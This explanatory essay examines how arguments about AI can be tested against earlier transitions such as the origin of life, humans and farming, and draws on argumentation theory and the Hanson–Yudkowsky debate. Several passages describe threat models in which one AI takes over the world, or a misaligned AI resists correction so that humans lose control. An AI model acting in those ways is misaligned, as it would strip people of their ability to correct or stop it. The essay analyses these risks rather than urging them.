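# Testing arguments about AI on the origins of life, humans and farming

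## What it means to test an AI argument on an earlier transition

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are hard to check because the events they predict have not happened yet. One common way to test such an argument is to apply its reasoning to an earlier change in the history of life or human society whose outcome is known. People who use this method hold that if the reasoning would have led to a false conclusion about the first living things, the first humans or the first farmers, nobody should rely on it for AI.

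The method has no settled name, but "substitution test" is a convenient one. It takes an argument about AI, called the target argument, and replaces AI with an earlier transition, meaning a past change that brought in a new kind of agent or a new way of living. The result is the parallel argument, or a parody if its conclusion is meant to look absurd. People use the test against both warnings that AI will be dangerous and assurances that it won't be.

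### How the test works

Take a very short target argument: "Nothing like superhuman AI has ever existed, so it never will."

1. Write the argument out with a blank where "AI" stands: "Nothing like ___ has ever existed, so it never will." Unspoken premises should go in as well, since the fault often sits there.
2. Fill the blank with an earlier transition, and move the speaker back to a time before it. An observer of the lifeless Earth now reasons that nothing like a living thing has ever existed, so none ever will.
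3. Check whether the premises hold in the earlier case. On the lifeless Earth, this one does.
4. Compare the conclusion with what happened. Life appeared, so a true premise has led to a false conclusion, and novelty alone cannot rule a thing out.

Many tests give a less clear result. If the premises are false of the earlier case, we learn nothing about the target argument. If the premises and the conclusion are both true, the argument has passed one test, but that doesn't show it is right, because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion by luck. If the premises are true and the conclusion is false, this counts against the target argument only under certain conditions, above all that the same mechanism (the causal process that is supposed to lead from premises to conclusion) operates in both cases.

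### The earlier transitions

Writers on AI disagree about which changes belong on a list of earlier transitions. The economist Robin Hanson counts animal brains (about 600 million years ago), humans (2 million), farming (10,000) and industry (200), because each brought a new and faster rate of growth. His list appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks farming is too small a change to include, and would compare self-improving AI only with the origin of life. He also complains that using a single word for brains, farming, industry and AI nearly assumes the conclusion. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* sets out the eight "major evolutionary transitions" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995, which run from molecules gathering in compartments to human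 societies with language. The chapter argues for adding farming and industry to these eight, with AI as a possible further entry.

Four transitions are enough to follow most of the arguments.

**First life** has no agreed date, but it must be older than the most recent common ancestor of everything now alive. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody and colleagues, 2024) dates that ancestor to about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the reconstructed ancestor already had a genome as large as that of some modern bacteria and a rudimentary immune system, and it probably lived among many other lineages that have since died out. When life began, a pattern could copy itself with errors, and the errors that copied better became more common. Nothing earlier worked like that. As Yudkowsky points out, a star that burned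 for a long time did not pass its long burning on to other stars.

**Humans with language** are hard to date. The earliest evidence of *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025). The best evidence for language is indirect. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) reason that every human population today has full language, so the capacity for it must predate the first split between populations, which they put at about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. Researchers still dispute when people began to speak. Language let know-how accumulate faster, since people could now learn from each other's discoveries without waiting for their genes to change. Hanson's figure of 2 million years is for a much earlier point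 in the human line, and a test that depends on speed can give different results depending on which event the writer means.

**Farming** began about 12,000 years ago. Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, count at least six to ten independent origins. At first, farming often yielded fewer calories for the effort than foraging, but it packed more edible species into the same land and so supported far denser populations. Stored surpluses, property and social rank followed.

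**Industry** started in Britain in the late 1700s, when machines and coal began to replace muscle and moved work from fields to factories. Longman and Shaw write that Manchester's population grew sixfold between 1771 and 1831, and that the world has used more energy since 1950 than in the previous 12,000 years or so.

### The arguments under test

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a *fast takeoff* think this could take days or months, and many of them think a single system or project would end up ahead of everyone else. Hanson summarized their case in order to answer it. In his summary, a machine intelligence can rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The argument continues that the smarter the machine gets, the faster it improves, and that a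 faster growth rate eventually overcomes any initial disadvantage, so one computer might go within days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky preferred to describe growth curves, arguing that when a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, progress either stays flat or, past some threshold, explodes. In 2008 Hanson gave the sudden rise of a single system less than a 1% chance and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Both were discussing programs that people would code by hand, while today's systems learn from data.

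A second family of arguments concerns *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, so developers may end up with a capable system that has the wrong goal. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from achieving that goal. The feared result is *loss of control*, where humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

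Other arguments are *skeptical*. Some skeptics think AI will stay limited, because it only imitates its training data or because real intelligence needs something that machines lack. Others accept that AI may become capable but expect it to be harmless, as one more tool that does what its owners tell it.

The takeoff argument assumes that a group whose growth feeds on itself will outgrow the rest and end up with everything. Farming fits the first part of this claim fairly well. Lenton and Scheffer describe a loop in which denser settlement produced more inventors, the inventors raised yields, and higher yields fed denser settlement. Farmers did spread at the expense of foragers, but no one group of farmers ended up with everything, and people in several parts of the world took up farming independently. First life gives the opposite result, since everything alive today descends from one ancestor.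 The outcome of the test therefore depends on the case chosen, and citing only one of the two settles it in advance. Hanson accepts the contrast and explains it mainly by information, which had become much "leakier" by the time of farming and industry, so that competitors could copy whoever was ahead.

The misalignment argument holds up better when it is applied to humans, with natural selection in the role of the developer. Selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who want many other things. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* uses the case in roughly this way. It argues that reproductive fitness still shapes and limits human culture but has failed to keep culture aligned with fitness, and that it did this better when culture changed slowly. The essay replies to Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which considers the comparison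 a poor one. The "sharp left turn" is a supposed point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead of its alignment. Pope notes that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information to the next. He argues that human evolution took its odd course because of how learning passes between generations, and that AI training need not share this feature.

A cruder warning is that a more capable kind of being replaces the kind that came before it, but this is false of several transitions on the biologists' list. Antikythera observes that complex cells did not replace bacteria, and that social insects did not replace solitary ones. These cases count against an unqualified prediction of extinction, but not against a warning about loss of control, because bacteria were never in control of anything.

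### A worked example: "it can only predict text"

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, first learns by predicting text. It reads a passage and guesses the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and training then adjusts it to guess better. Many people argue that a system trained only to predict text can do nothing else, so it cannot really reason or do mathematics.

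Applied to humans, the argument becomes that a species shaped only to reproduce can only reproduce. The premise is about as strong as premises in this field get, because natural selection favored traits only for their effect on survival and reproduction. The conclusion is plainly false, since people do algebra and some choose to be celibate.

The blogger Scott Alexander published this parallel in February 2026 in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The target argument needs the premise that nothing can do what its training did not directly reward, because it draws a conclusion about what a product can do from what the process that made it rewarded. The parallel succeeds because humans are a counterexample to that premise. There is also reason to expect the premise to fail for text, because predicting text is hard and training to do it rewards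 any ability that helps. Alexander gives the example of a child who hears a teacher say "three plus three is…" and learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word.

Alexander himself calls the analogy "slightly off". He says evolution corresponds to the AI company that chose the training method, while next-token prediction corresponds to something inside the brain. According to a neuroscience theory called predictive coding, brains learn by constantly predicting their next sensation. A tighter parallel would then be that a brain shaped to predict sensations can only predict sensations, which is just as false. This version matches the mechanism more closely, but a critic may reject predictive coding, whereas few parties to this dispute doubt that natural selection shaped humans. Alexander keeps the looser parallel for teaching.

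Neither version proves that language models think. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten reminded others that the post claims only that "it's just next token predictor" is a bad argument, not that models are as intelligent as people. Someone could drop that argument and still believe that models are bad at mathematics, and only evidence about models could settle whether they are.

That evidence arrived on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks, and his *Alpöge/Claude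 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they finished with no errors across all 175,187 files. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post about the proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", where "stochastic parrots" is a dismissive nickname for language models.

Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, so a determined skeptic might credit the human. That is harder to do with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to the *Quanta* report that *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises. A defender of the argument can still reply that today's models go through further training after text prediction, including training on human feedback, so the word "only" in the premise is false of them. But then the argument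 no longer applies to Claude or its rivals.

### Why people turn to the past

Nobody could have run that last check in 2008, and nobody can yet run it on most claims about takeoff or loss of control. But two people who will never agree on what AI will do in ten years can still look up when farming began and in how many places. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Hanson check whether they disagreed about the past before moving on to the future, because he thought the past might be much easier to discuss and such disagreements perhaps even possible to resolve.

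Yudkowsky was wary of going further than that. He thought past cases are a good guide when a new problem has the same underlying causes as the old ones, as when someone estimates a project's length from similar projects. When the causes have changed, he thought, people who rely on past cases end up arguing about which cases count as similar. He preferred to ask how a thing works. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, or because of how it acts where nerves meet muscles. The second kind of prediction can cover a case nobody has seen before.

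Hanson answered that all useful comparisons are between things that differ, and that which similarities matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. His example was a hammer and a mask with similar texture and colour. That similarity matters to someone choosing what to hang on a wall, but not to someone working out how hard the hammer is to carry around.

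## What logic says about refuting an argument with a parallel one

Hanson's hammer and mask leave open how to tell which similarities matter. Philosophers who study argumentation have a fairly specific answer for cases where the purpose is to refute an argument. They developed it using disputes about God, abortion and surveillance, and it applies to AI with little change.

Some people say they don't fear surveillance because they have nothing to hide. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American mass surveillance in 2013, replies that they might as well not care about free speech because they have nothing to say. Alhambra (2024), in *Argumentation by Analogy as a Comparison of Argumentative Relationships*, uses this exchange to explain what such an analogy compares. Snowden claims that "I have no use for this right today" is an equally bad reason for indifference in both cases, even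 though surveillance and speech have little in common. Similarly, someone who tests a prediction about AI by applying the same reasoning to the first farmers only has to think that the premises support the conclusion about equally well in both cases, not that AI resembles farming.

### How a parallel argument refutes

The terms "target argument" and "parallel argument" come from *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008). In one of its examples, someone argues that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people can't agree on what they are. An opponent answers that people also disagree about the exact heights of mountains, but nobody concludes that mountains have no height. So disagreement alone is not a sufficient reason to deny that something exists.

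Juthe holds that the strength of such a reply depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, how clearly the parallel argument's premises are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. The mountain example is strong on the last two criteria and weaker on the first. He notes that a defender will object that independent observers can check that a mountain is there, which nobody can do with a moral principle. Even a reply that fully met all three criteria would not settle whether moral principles exist, because refuting an argument does not refute the belief it supports.

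Unlike a parallel argument, a counterexample is either a case that falsifies a general statement or a possible situation in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion false. Either kind defeats an argument meant to establish its conclusion with certainty. But Juthe considers counterexamples generally useless against arguments meant to show only that a conclusion is likely. Suppose a doctor infers from Jane's fever and red spots that she has measles. A patient with the same symptoms but no measles would refute the statement that everyone with those symptoms has measles, but the doctor never said that. A parallel argument can still weaken the doctor's inference, because it challenges how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

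Both kinds of argument appear in debates about AI. The claim that a text predictor can only predict text depends on a universal premise, and people who do algebra are a true counterexample to that premise. Most arguments about takeoff or misalignment are more like the doctor's argument.

Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, call the method an argument about arguments, which holds that two of them "stand or fall together". They think people need it most in a stand-off, where each side finds the other's premises irrelevant or question-begging. To resolve the stand-off, someone finds a different argument that both sides already judge the same way, shows that it has the same underlying structure as the disputed one, and concludes that the same judgement applies to both. The method can therefore support an argument as well as refute one. Yudkowsky's proposal that he and Hanson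 settle questions about the past before questions about the future was an attempt to escape such a stand-off.

Woods and Hudak hold that a difference between two arguments breaks the parallel only if it affects whether the conclusion follows. Their main example is a story that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson told in 1971. You wake up connected to a famous violinist whose kidneys have failed. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you because only your blood type matches his, and he will die if you unplug yourself. Thomson used the story to defend abortion after rape against the argument that a right to life always outweighs a right over one's own body.

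Woods and Hudak reduce the story to its structure. One person depends on another for life, without the other's consent and for an unknown length of time, and the arrangement ruins the other's mobility, privacy, social life and income. They grant that ending such an arrangement is permissible. They then argue that pregnancy generally lacks most of these features, and that a story weakened enough to fit pregnancy might no longer justify the same verdict. This difficulty applies to other parallel arguments too, whether or not readers agree with them about pregnancy. Farming and AI can easily be made to match by describing each only as "a new way of producing things spreads", but very little about either follows from so general a description.

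### Gaunilo's island

The best-known parody in philosophy targets a proof of God's existence that Anselm, a monk who later became archbishop of Canterbury, set out in his *Proslogion* around 1078. Anselm defined God as something than which nothing greater can be thought. He argued that even a person who denies that God exists understands this phrase, so the being exists at least in that person's mind. But a being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind. If God existed only in the mind, we could think of something greater, which contradicts the definition. So God exists in reality.

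Gaunilo, a monk at Marmoutier in France, answered with a parallel argument about a lost island more excellent than any other land. We understand the description, so the island exists in our minds. An island that exists in reality is more excellent than one that exists only in the mind, so the island must be real. Gaunilo wrote that if someone tried to persuade him of this, he would think the man was joking, or wouldn't know which of them was the greater fool.

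Hardly anyone has argued that the island exists, and the dispute has been about whether the two arguments are parallel. Anselm replied that his reasoning works only for the one thing than which nothing greater can be thought, and he promised to find the island and give it to Gaunilo if Gaunilo could make the reasoning fit anything else. Alvin Plantinga gave the reply its standard modern form in the 1970s. Whatever makes an island great, such as palm trees and coconuts, has no natural upper limit, since one more coconut is always possible. "The greatest conceivable island" therefore describes nothing that could exist. Knowledge does have an upper limit, knowing everything, and Anselm's argument relies on such limits.

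Plantinga's reply is respectable because it names a feature that the original argument uses and the parody lacks. Replying that God is not an island would have been true but no help to Anselm. Still, Plantinga's reply answers one parody at most, and later critics replaced the island with things that seem to have a limit, such as a greatest possible devil. Even a successful parody may not show where the original argument goes wrong. The most famous diagnosis, that existence is not a quality that makes a thing greater, came from Immanuel Kant seven centuries after Gaunilo.

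### Why a shared form is not enough

It is tempting to say that two arguments are parallel when they have the same logical form. The philosopher Gerald Massey showed in papers from 1975 onwards why this won't do. An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Massey held that logicians can prove an argument valid by pointing to its form but cannot prove one invalid that way, because the same argument has several forms at once. Finocchiaro, in *Arguments, Meta-arguments, and Metadialogues*, discusses an example that Massey devised:

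- If God created something, God created everything.
- God created everything.
- So God created something.

Massey's argument has the form of a textbook fallacy called affirming the consequent. A critic could offer a parody with the same form: if New York is the capital of the United States, then Boston is not; Boston is not; so New York is the capital. The parody is plainly bad, but Massey's argument is valid. If God created everything, then God created something (provided that anything exists), so the argument's first premise isn't needed. The parody shares the fallacious form but lacks the valid inference from "everything" to "something".

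Davies (2012) gives an extreme version of the difficulty in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*. Every argument has the form "something, therefore something", including "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain". If sharing a form with a bad argument were enough, this example would refute every argument, including the refutation itself. Finocchiaro's answer, which he takes from the logician Erik Krabbe, is that the critic must also show that the shared form captures the gist of the target argument, meaning whatever was supposed to make it work. That seems right, but the critic can't identify the gist from the argument's grammar and so has to know something about the subject.

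The gist of an argument about the future is usually a causal claim. Alhambra (2023), in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*, describes two relations in any analogy: a horizontal relation, which is the match between the two cases, and a vertical relation, which links the matching features to the conclusion. Bartha (2010), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, builds his theory on the vertical relation. He asks the arguer to state how the features lead to the conclusion in the known case, whether by causing it or by logically implying it, and to give some reason to think the same link could hold in the new case. Juthe (2019), in *A Defense of Analogy Inference as Sui generis*, similarly requires that the shared feature help determine the property the arguer wants to carry over.

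John Stuart Mill's example of the moon shows how much this excludes. Mill imagined that we knew only that the moon resembles the earth in having volcanoes, turning on its axis, obeying gravity and getting about as much sunlight. He thought these resemblances would make lunar inhabitants more probable. But turning on an axis doesn't produce inhabitants. Life as we know it needs liquid water, which the moon's surface lacks, and more resemblances of this kind wouldn't make up for that.

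Stating the link also shows which part of the target argument an earlier transition can test. Farming had the feedback loop that the takeoff argument relies on, but rivals could copy the leading farmers, which the argument assumes they can't do with AI. Farming is therefore a fair test of the claim about growth, but it is a poor test of the claim about a single winner unless AI developers turn out to be as easy to copy as early farmers were.

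### How a defender can answer

Van Laar (2014), in *Arguments from parallel reasoning*, asks when it is correct to argue by parallel, a method that is indirect and possibly superficial. He treats an argument as something two sides produce together, so one side offers a parallel for the other to answer. In his example, someone wants the Amsterdam police to use camera drones because they are cost-effective. The opponent agrees that they are but worries about privacy. The first speaker replies that she would accept cameras on satellites for their cost-effectiveness, despite the same worry, and that the reasoning about drones is comparable.

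Alhambra's 2023 paper sorts criticisms of an argument into what he calls objections, rebuttals and refutations, which fit the drone dispute well. She could object to a premise by saying that she wouldn't accept the satellites either. She could offer a rebuttal by pointing to an unmet condition, namely that cost outweighs privacy only when a camera can't make out faces, and a low-flying drone's camera can. Or she could offer a refutation by accepting the comparison as far as it goes and giving a stronger reason on the other side, for example that drones might fall on people in crowded streets.

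The first of these answers, disputing the other side's assumed verdict on the parallel case, is often the easiest. Juthe's 2008 paper describes someone who argues that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol. An opponent replies that this is like arguing that driving without a seat belt should be legal because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding. The reply works only on people who support seat-belt laws, and a consistent libertarian can answer that driving without a seat belt should be legal too. Parallels drawn from history are harder to dispute this way, since nobody can deny that life appeared. That is probably their main advantage over invented cases.

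A reply that points to a difference is harder to judge, because a determined defender can always find one. Juthe complains of debaters who answer every comparison with "that's not the same thing". One remedy appears in the arguments of the twelfth-century Tibetan logician Phya pa Chos kyi seng ge, as described by Hugon (2008). One speaker answers a thesis with a parallel thesis about an unrelated subject, then copies each of his interlocutor's replies into that subject. This technique can help test whether a claimed difference matters. Suppose a defender says that the comparison with early humans fails because AI is "completely new". Humans were completely new once too, so the defender could use the same reply to defend the bad argument about them, and newness cannot be the difference that matters.

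Juthe suggests another way to deal with an evasive opponent. If the opponent's argument depends on a universal premise, the critic can present the awkward case as a counterexample to that premise. The opponent then has to produce a better principle and can't just complain about the comparison.

Using a parallel argument can also lower readers' opinion of the writer. Juthe reports research by Bryan Whaley on two versions of a passage in favour of limited whaling. One compared a total ban to giving up pork because a single breed of pig was dying out, and the other made the same point without an analogy. Readers judged the writer who used the analogy to be less ethical and less competent.

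### Three possible results

When critic and defender have finished, the test can have one of three results.

**The parallel refutes the inference.** The philosopher Ted Sider used a parallel to refute an argument for souls that he attributes to Richard Swinburne. The original argument is that necessarily, if I go on existing without any of my old physical stuff, I have a soul; possibly I do go on existing that way; so I have a soul. Sider's parallel is that necessarily, if Bill Clinton is a bachelor, he is unmarried; possibly he is a bachelor; so he is unmarried. Both premises of the parallel are true, but Clinton is married. Better evidence for the original's premises wouldn't rescue it, because the mistake is the step from "possibly" to "actually".

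**The parallel exposes a hidden premise.** Juthe's best example comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who was answering an argument that Henry Sidgwick stated without endorsing. Its premises are that what I have most reason to do is always what will make me happiest and always what morality requires, and that these two would sometimes conflict without a moral government of the universe. The conclusion is that there must be such a government, presumably a god. Mackie compared this to a general who knows that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army will be wiped out unless it withdraws. The general is certain that he must neither let it be wiped out nor withdraw, since withdrawing would betray his allies, so he concludes that the enemy is not advancing in such strength. Both arguments depend on the unstated premise that a conviction about what we ought to do can settle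 what the facts are.

When a parallel argument exposes a hidden premise, the speaker can revise the original argument, and the revised version needs a new test. Consider the claim that superhuman AI will never exist because nothing like it ever has. The origin of life shows that this argument depends on the premise that nothing new ever happens. The speaker could answer that they meant only that people have tried to build such a thing for decades and failed. The lifeless earth doesn't test that argument, because nobody there was trying to create anything. A better test would be an invention that people achieved after failing for a long time, such as powered flight.

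Juthe also uses the example of the general to argue against a common view, which he attributes to the philosophers Trudy Govier and Irving Copi, that parallel arguments must share a logical form. Sidgwick's argument looks valid on its stated premises and the general's does not, yet they contain the same mistake. Juthe concludes that the parts of the two arguments, and how those parts relate, must match. This disagreement makes little difference to most substitution tests, because the critic changes only the subject and keeps the rest of the wording.

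**The parallel shows nothing.** This happens when the premises are false of the earlier case, or when the mechanism is missing, as Plantinga says of the island. Two parallels can also seem to cancel out. In David Hume's *Dialogues*, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so had a designer. Philo answers that it also resembles a plant and so grew from a seed. If the two arguments are about equally good, neither should convince anyone. First life and farming seem to cancel out in this way when critics use them to test the takeoff argument, but they do so only if both cases match AI equally well. One may match better, depending on how easily others could copy the leader.

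### Five conditions

A substitution test must meet five conditions to refute its target. The first three follow from Juthe's measures of strength and use Bartha's causal or logical link as the standard for what counts as parallel.

1. The premises must be true of the earlier case. This fails when the words carry over but the facts don't, as when someone tests an argument about machines that deliberately redesign themselves on the first cells, which redesigned nothing on purpose.
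2. The same mechanism must lead from premises to conclusion in both cases. This fails when the cases share only a form, like Massey's argument and the one about New York, or only a list of features, like Mill's earth and moon.
3. The conclusion must be false of the earlier case. This fails when the outcome depends on a choice of dates or definitions, so that the rise of humans counts as "sudden" on one timescale and slow on another.
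4. The critic must choose the case fairly, ideally by a rule fixed before looking at the outcome. This fails when the critic goes looking for a failure, which is a common complaint about writers of imaginary dialogues, or when only the survivors of a transition left any record of it.
5. The target claim must be strong enough for one case to damage it. This fails when the claim was only that something usually happens, or that it might.

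The last two conditions have no counterpart in Gaunilo's dispute. It doesn't matter why he picked an island, because an argument offered as a proof must hold in every case, including those its critics choose. Predictions about AI are seldom offered as proofs, and when someone argues only that an outcome is likely, it matters a great deal how the critic found the case.

### What one failure does to a claim of likelihood

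*The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms* (Bowles, 1999) gives this example: most logic papers are too long, so this logic paper is too long. The argument is invalid but still a reasonable bet, and one short logic paper doesn't refute it. Pima Open's textbook chapter *Refutation by Analogy* says that parallel arguments can't conclusively refute arguments like this.

Suppose a target argument depends on the rule that when its premises are true, its conclusion is true 90% of the time. The rival view is that the premises have no bearing on the conclusion, which is true 50% of the time. You start out thinking the two equally likely, so out of 200 possible worlds, the rule is right in 100 and the rival view in the other 100. If you test one case with true premises in each world, the conclusion is false in 10 of the first group and 50 of the second. If you see a false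 conclusion, you are in one of those 60 worlds, and the rule is right in 10 of them. Your belief in the rule falls from 50% to about 17%.

That seriously weakens the rule but doesn't refute it, and it assumes that the critic did everything properly. Someone who began 90% sure of the rule would still be 64% sure. The probability would drop to zero only for a claim that the conclusion *always* follows. The table starts from even odds each time and varies how the critic found the case.

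| What the critic reports | Chance of this if the rule is right | Chance of this if the premises tell us nothing | Belief in the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, in a case that shares the mechanism | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| One failure, with a 50% chance that the case lacks the mechanism | 30% | 50% | 37.5% |
| A failure found by searching four cases | 34% | 94% | 27% |
| All four cases, exactly one of which failed | 29% | 25% | 54% |
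| A failure the critic was certain to find | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, a case without the mechanism is a coin toss even if the rule is right. Of the 100 worlds where the rule is right, 50 have the mechanism and produce 5 failures, while the other 50 produce 25. Adding the rival's 50 failures makes 80, and the rule is right in 30 of them, or 37.5%. This also explains why defenders so often answer a failed case by saying that it was the wrong kind of case. If the rule is right, 25 of its 30 failures come from cases that lack the mechanism, so someone who is sure of the rule should be 83% confident that a failed case lacked it. To an outsider, that answer looks just like an excuse, so both sides have good reason to agree on the mechanism before anyone looks up the outcome.

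The last three rows cover a critic who chooses which cases to report. If the critic has so many cases to search that a failure is bound to turn up under either view, finding one is no evidence, and belief stays at 50%. With only four cases to search, a failure is still some evidence against the rule. But if the other three cases went as the rule predicted and the critic left them out, someone who saw all four results should become slightly *more* confident in the rule, because one failure in four is a little more likely under a 90% rule than under a coin toss.

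Several failures can weaken a rule more than one can. If two fairly chosen cases share the mechanism and both fail, belief in the rule would fall to about 4%. If each case has a separate 50% chance of lacking the mechanism, the same two failures would leave belief at 26%. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, but the earlier transitions are not, because farming required humans and humans required first life.

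## Dialogues in which earlier observers doubt life and humans

Yudkowsky writes scenes in which an observer who has seen only the universe so far dismisses what is about to happen, such as the arrival of life or humans, for reasons that people now give about AI. Nobody was around to doubt the first living things, so he has to invent the doubters. A critic can check how the transition turned out, but the scene is useful only to the extent that the invented doubter reasons like people who doubt AI today.

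### The spirit who couldn't believe in squirrels

Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* (2008) features a spirit that has watched the universe for nine billion lifeless years. It has seen only things that form easily by accident or last a long time, such as stars and helium atoms. Then a molecule in a tidal pool starts copying itself. If someone told the spirit that this would lead to squirrels, it would think that person was insane.

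Arithmetic supports the spirit's doubts. Yudkowsky measures how special a thing is in bits, where each extra bit halves the chance of getting it by accident. A 40-bit thing turns up about once in a trillion random tries, and nobody should expect a 1,000-bit thing to arise by accident anywhere in the universe.

That is correct for blind chance, but not for a process that keeps its successes. If you need 40 coins to land heads and toss all 40 together each time, you will need about a trillion attempts. If you leave the heads on the table and toss only the tails again, you will usually finish in about seven rounds. Natural selection is far less efficient, because every ancestor of the squirrel also had to survive and breed, but it too builds on what has already worked.

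Errors in copying mattered more than copying itself, because some errors made the copies better at replicating. Copying alone would not have been enough. If, as Yudkowsky supposes, a replicator had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself, the chance of coming across one would still be only one in 10<sup>20</sup>. One reader objected that lifeless things also search, since lightning finds a short path to the ground, but one bolt's path does not improve the next bolt's.

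Yudkowsky has in mind the objection that no existing trend points to such an abrupt change from AI. The spirit had nine billion years of trend to go on, and it didn't help the spirit foresee life. Yudkowsky thinks only someone who worked out the effects of copying with errors could have foreseen it, and he doesn't claim he would have. He says he might have expected the replicator to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

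The doubter's guess that a replicator would never spread beyond its pool is more reasonable than it looks. Nobody knows how many replicators formed before one spread. Yudkowsky doubts that any failed, because if replicators formed easily, life should be common among the stars. Another reader asked how anyone could know that the rare step was life and not intelligence. If earlier replicators did die out, a doubter who made the same guess each time would have been wrong only once, about the replicator we descend from. The origin of life shows that a tiny local event can remake a planet, but it is almost no evidence of how often such events do.

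A third reader thought that the scene's criticism did not apply to Hanson, its real target. The spirit cannot conceive of what is coming, whereas Hanson already expected an upheaval, caused by software copies of human brains. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson put the chance that his series of past growth jumps would *not* continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. With that much doubt, he was not relying on the trend the way the spirit does.

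First life also had nobody to share or trade improvements with because, as Yudkowsky points out, nothing else was searching for any. An AI would start out among billions of people and many other AIs, so first life is a poor guide to whether one system would end up with everything.

### The Skeptic and the Believer

Four days later Yudkowsky published *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue set when humans are just acquiring language. Its two speakers have never seen an intelligence, not even their own. The Believer thinks that brains building on each other's ideas will design complex machines within centuries. This appalls the Skeptic, who had assumed the Believer meant that brains would be perhaps 50% faster than natural selection.

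The Skeptic first argues from lack of precedent, since animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. People say much the same about computers, which have been getting faster for decades without taking over anything. The Believer answers that the first replicator had no precedent either, so a lack of precedent alone doesn't show that something won't happen. The Skeptic's stronger argument is that the long record of uneventful animal brains is evidence that brains alone aren't enough. That evidence was misleading only because humans could also talk.

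The Skeptic then argues that the replicator is a precedent for the opposite conclusion, since the history of life shows that good designs take millions of years to find. This inference is faulty because the slowness came from natural selection, and the Skeptic is applying it to something that works differently. The equivalent mistake about AI is to assume that future research will go at the speed of past research. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to people who extend Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, into a future with superhuman AI. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend, and he sees no reason for it to hold when something faster does the engineering.

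The Skeptic next argues from diminishing returns. A hand axe is crude compared with a dividing cell, and perhaps brains are good only for quick, rough work. Skeptics of AI similarly say that each further gain in ability will be harder to achieve than the last. The suspicion is reasonable, since many things do run into diminishing returns and an observer at the time couldn't have known when brains would, but the Skeptic is too sure of it. The Believer replies that brains have kept getting bigger, so bigger brains must still be an advantage. The Skeptic suggests that this is just sexual selection, and neither can settle it. The objection failed because of how human brains and culture turned out, so whether it fails for AI depends on facts about AI.

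One objection concerns ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Brains can't use ribosomes to build things, so the Skeptic expects clever hominids just to run around the plains in highly optimized patterns until they fall over. The equivalent argument about AI is that a program without hands can't do much in the physical world. Both arguments wrongly assume that a newcomer must build things the way existing builders do. Humans used their hands and fire instead, and eventually got bacteria to make proteins to order.

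Yet the Believer's answer, "They'll think of a way", isn't much of an argument. You could say the same of dolphins, which have large brains but have never built a machine. Whether a mind finds a way depends partly on what it can act on, which for an AI includes what it is connected to and who will do things for it.

In the last objection, the Skeptic expects chimpanzees to be 95% as good as hominids at trading ideas, because they share 95% of their genome. People similarly infer that no AI developer can get far ahead of its competitors, because they share most of their methods. The inference is bad, because the proportion of parts that two things share doesn't measure how similarly they perform. A car without spark plugs and a car without hubcaps both have well over 95% of the parts of a working car, but only the one without hubcaps drives. When the Skeptic asks why the difference between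 chimpanzees and hominids should matter so much, the Believer says "Good question" and offers several guesses, from compound interest on childhood learning to a threshold in the nature of thought. Refuting the Skeptic's inference doesn't show that the gap would be large, which only facts about brains could do.

The Skeptic also expects hominids to keep trading with chimpanzees, citing the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. People make the same argument about humans and AI. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth. A reader added that the principle leaves out the option of killing the other party and taking what it has. Ricardo's principle is sound, but the Skeptic wrongly applies it without checking that its assumptions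 hold, and they would need to be checked again for AI.

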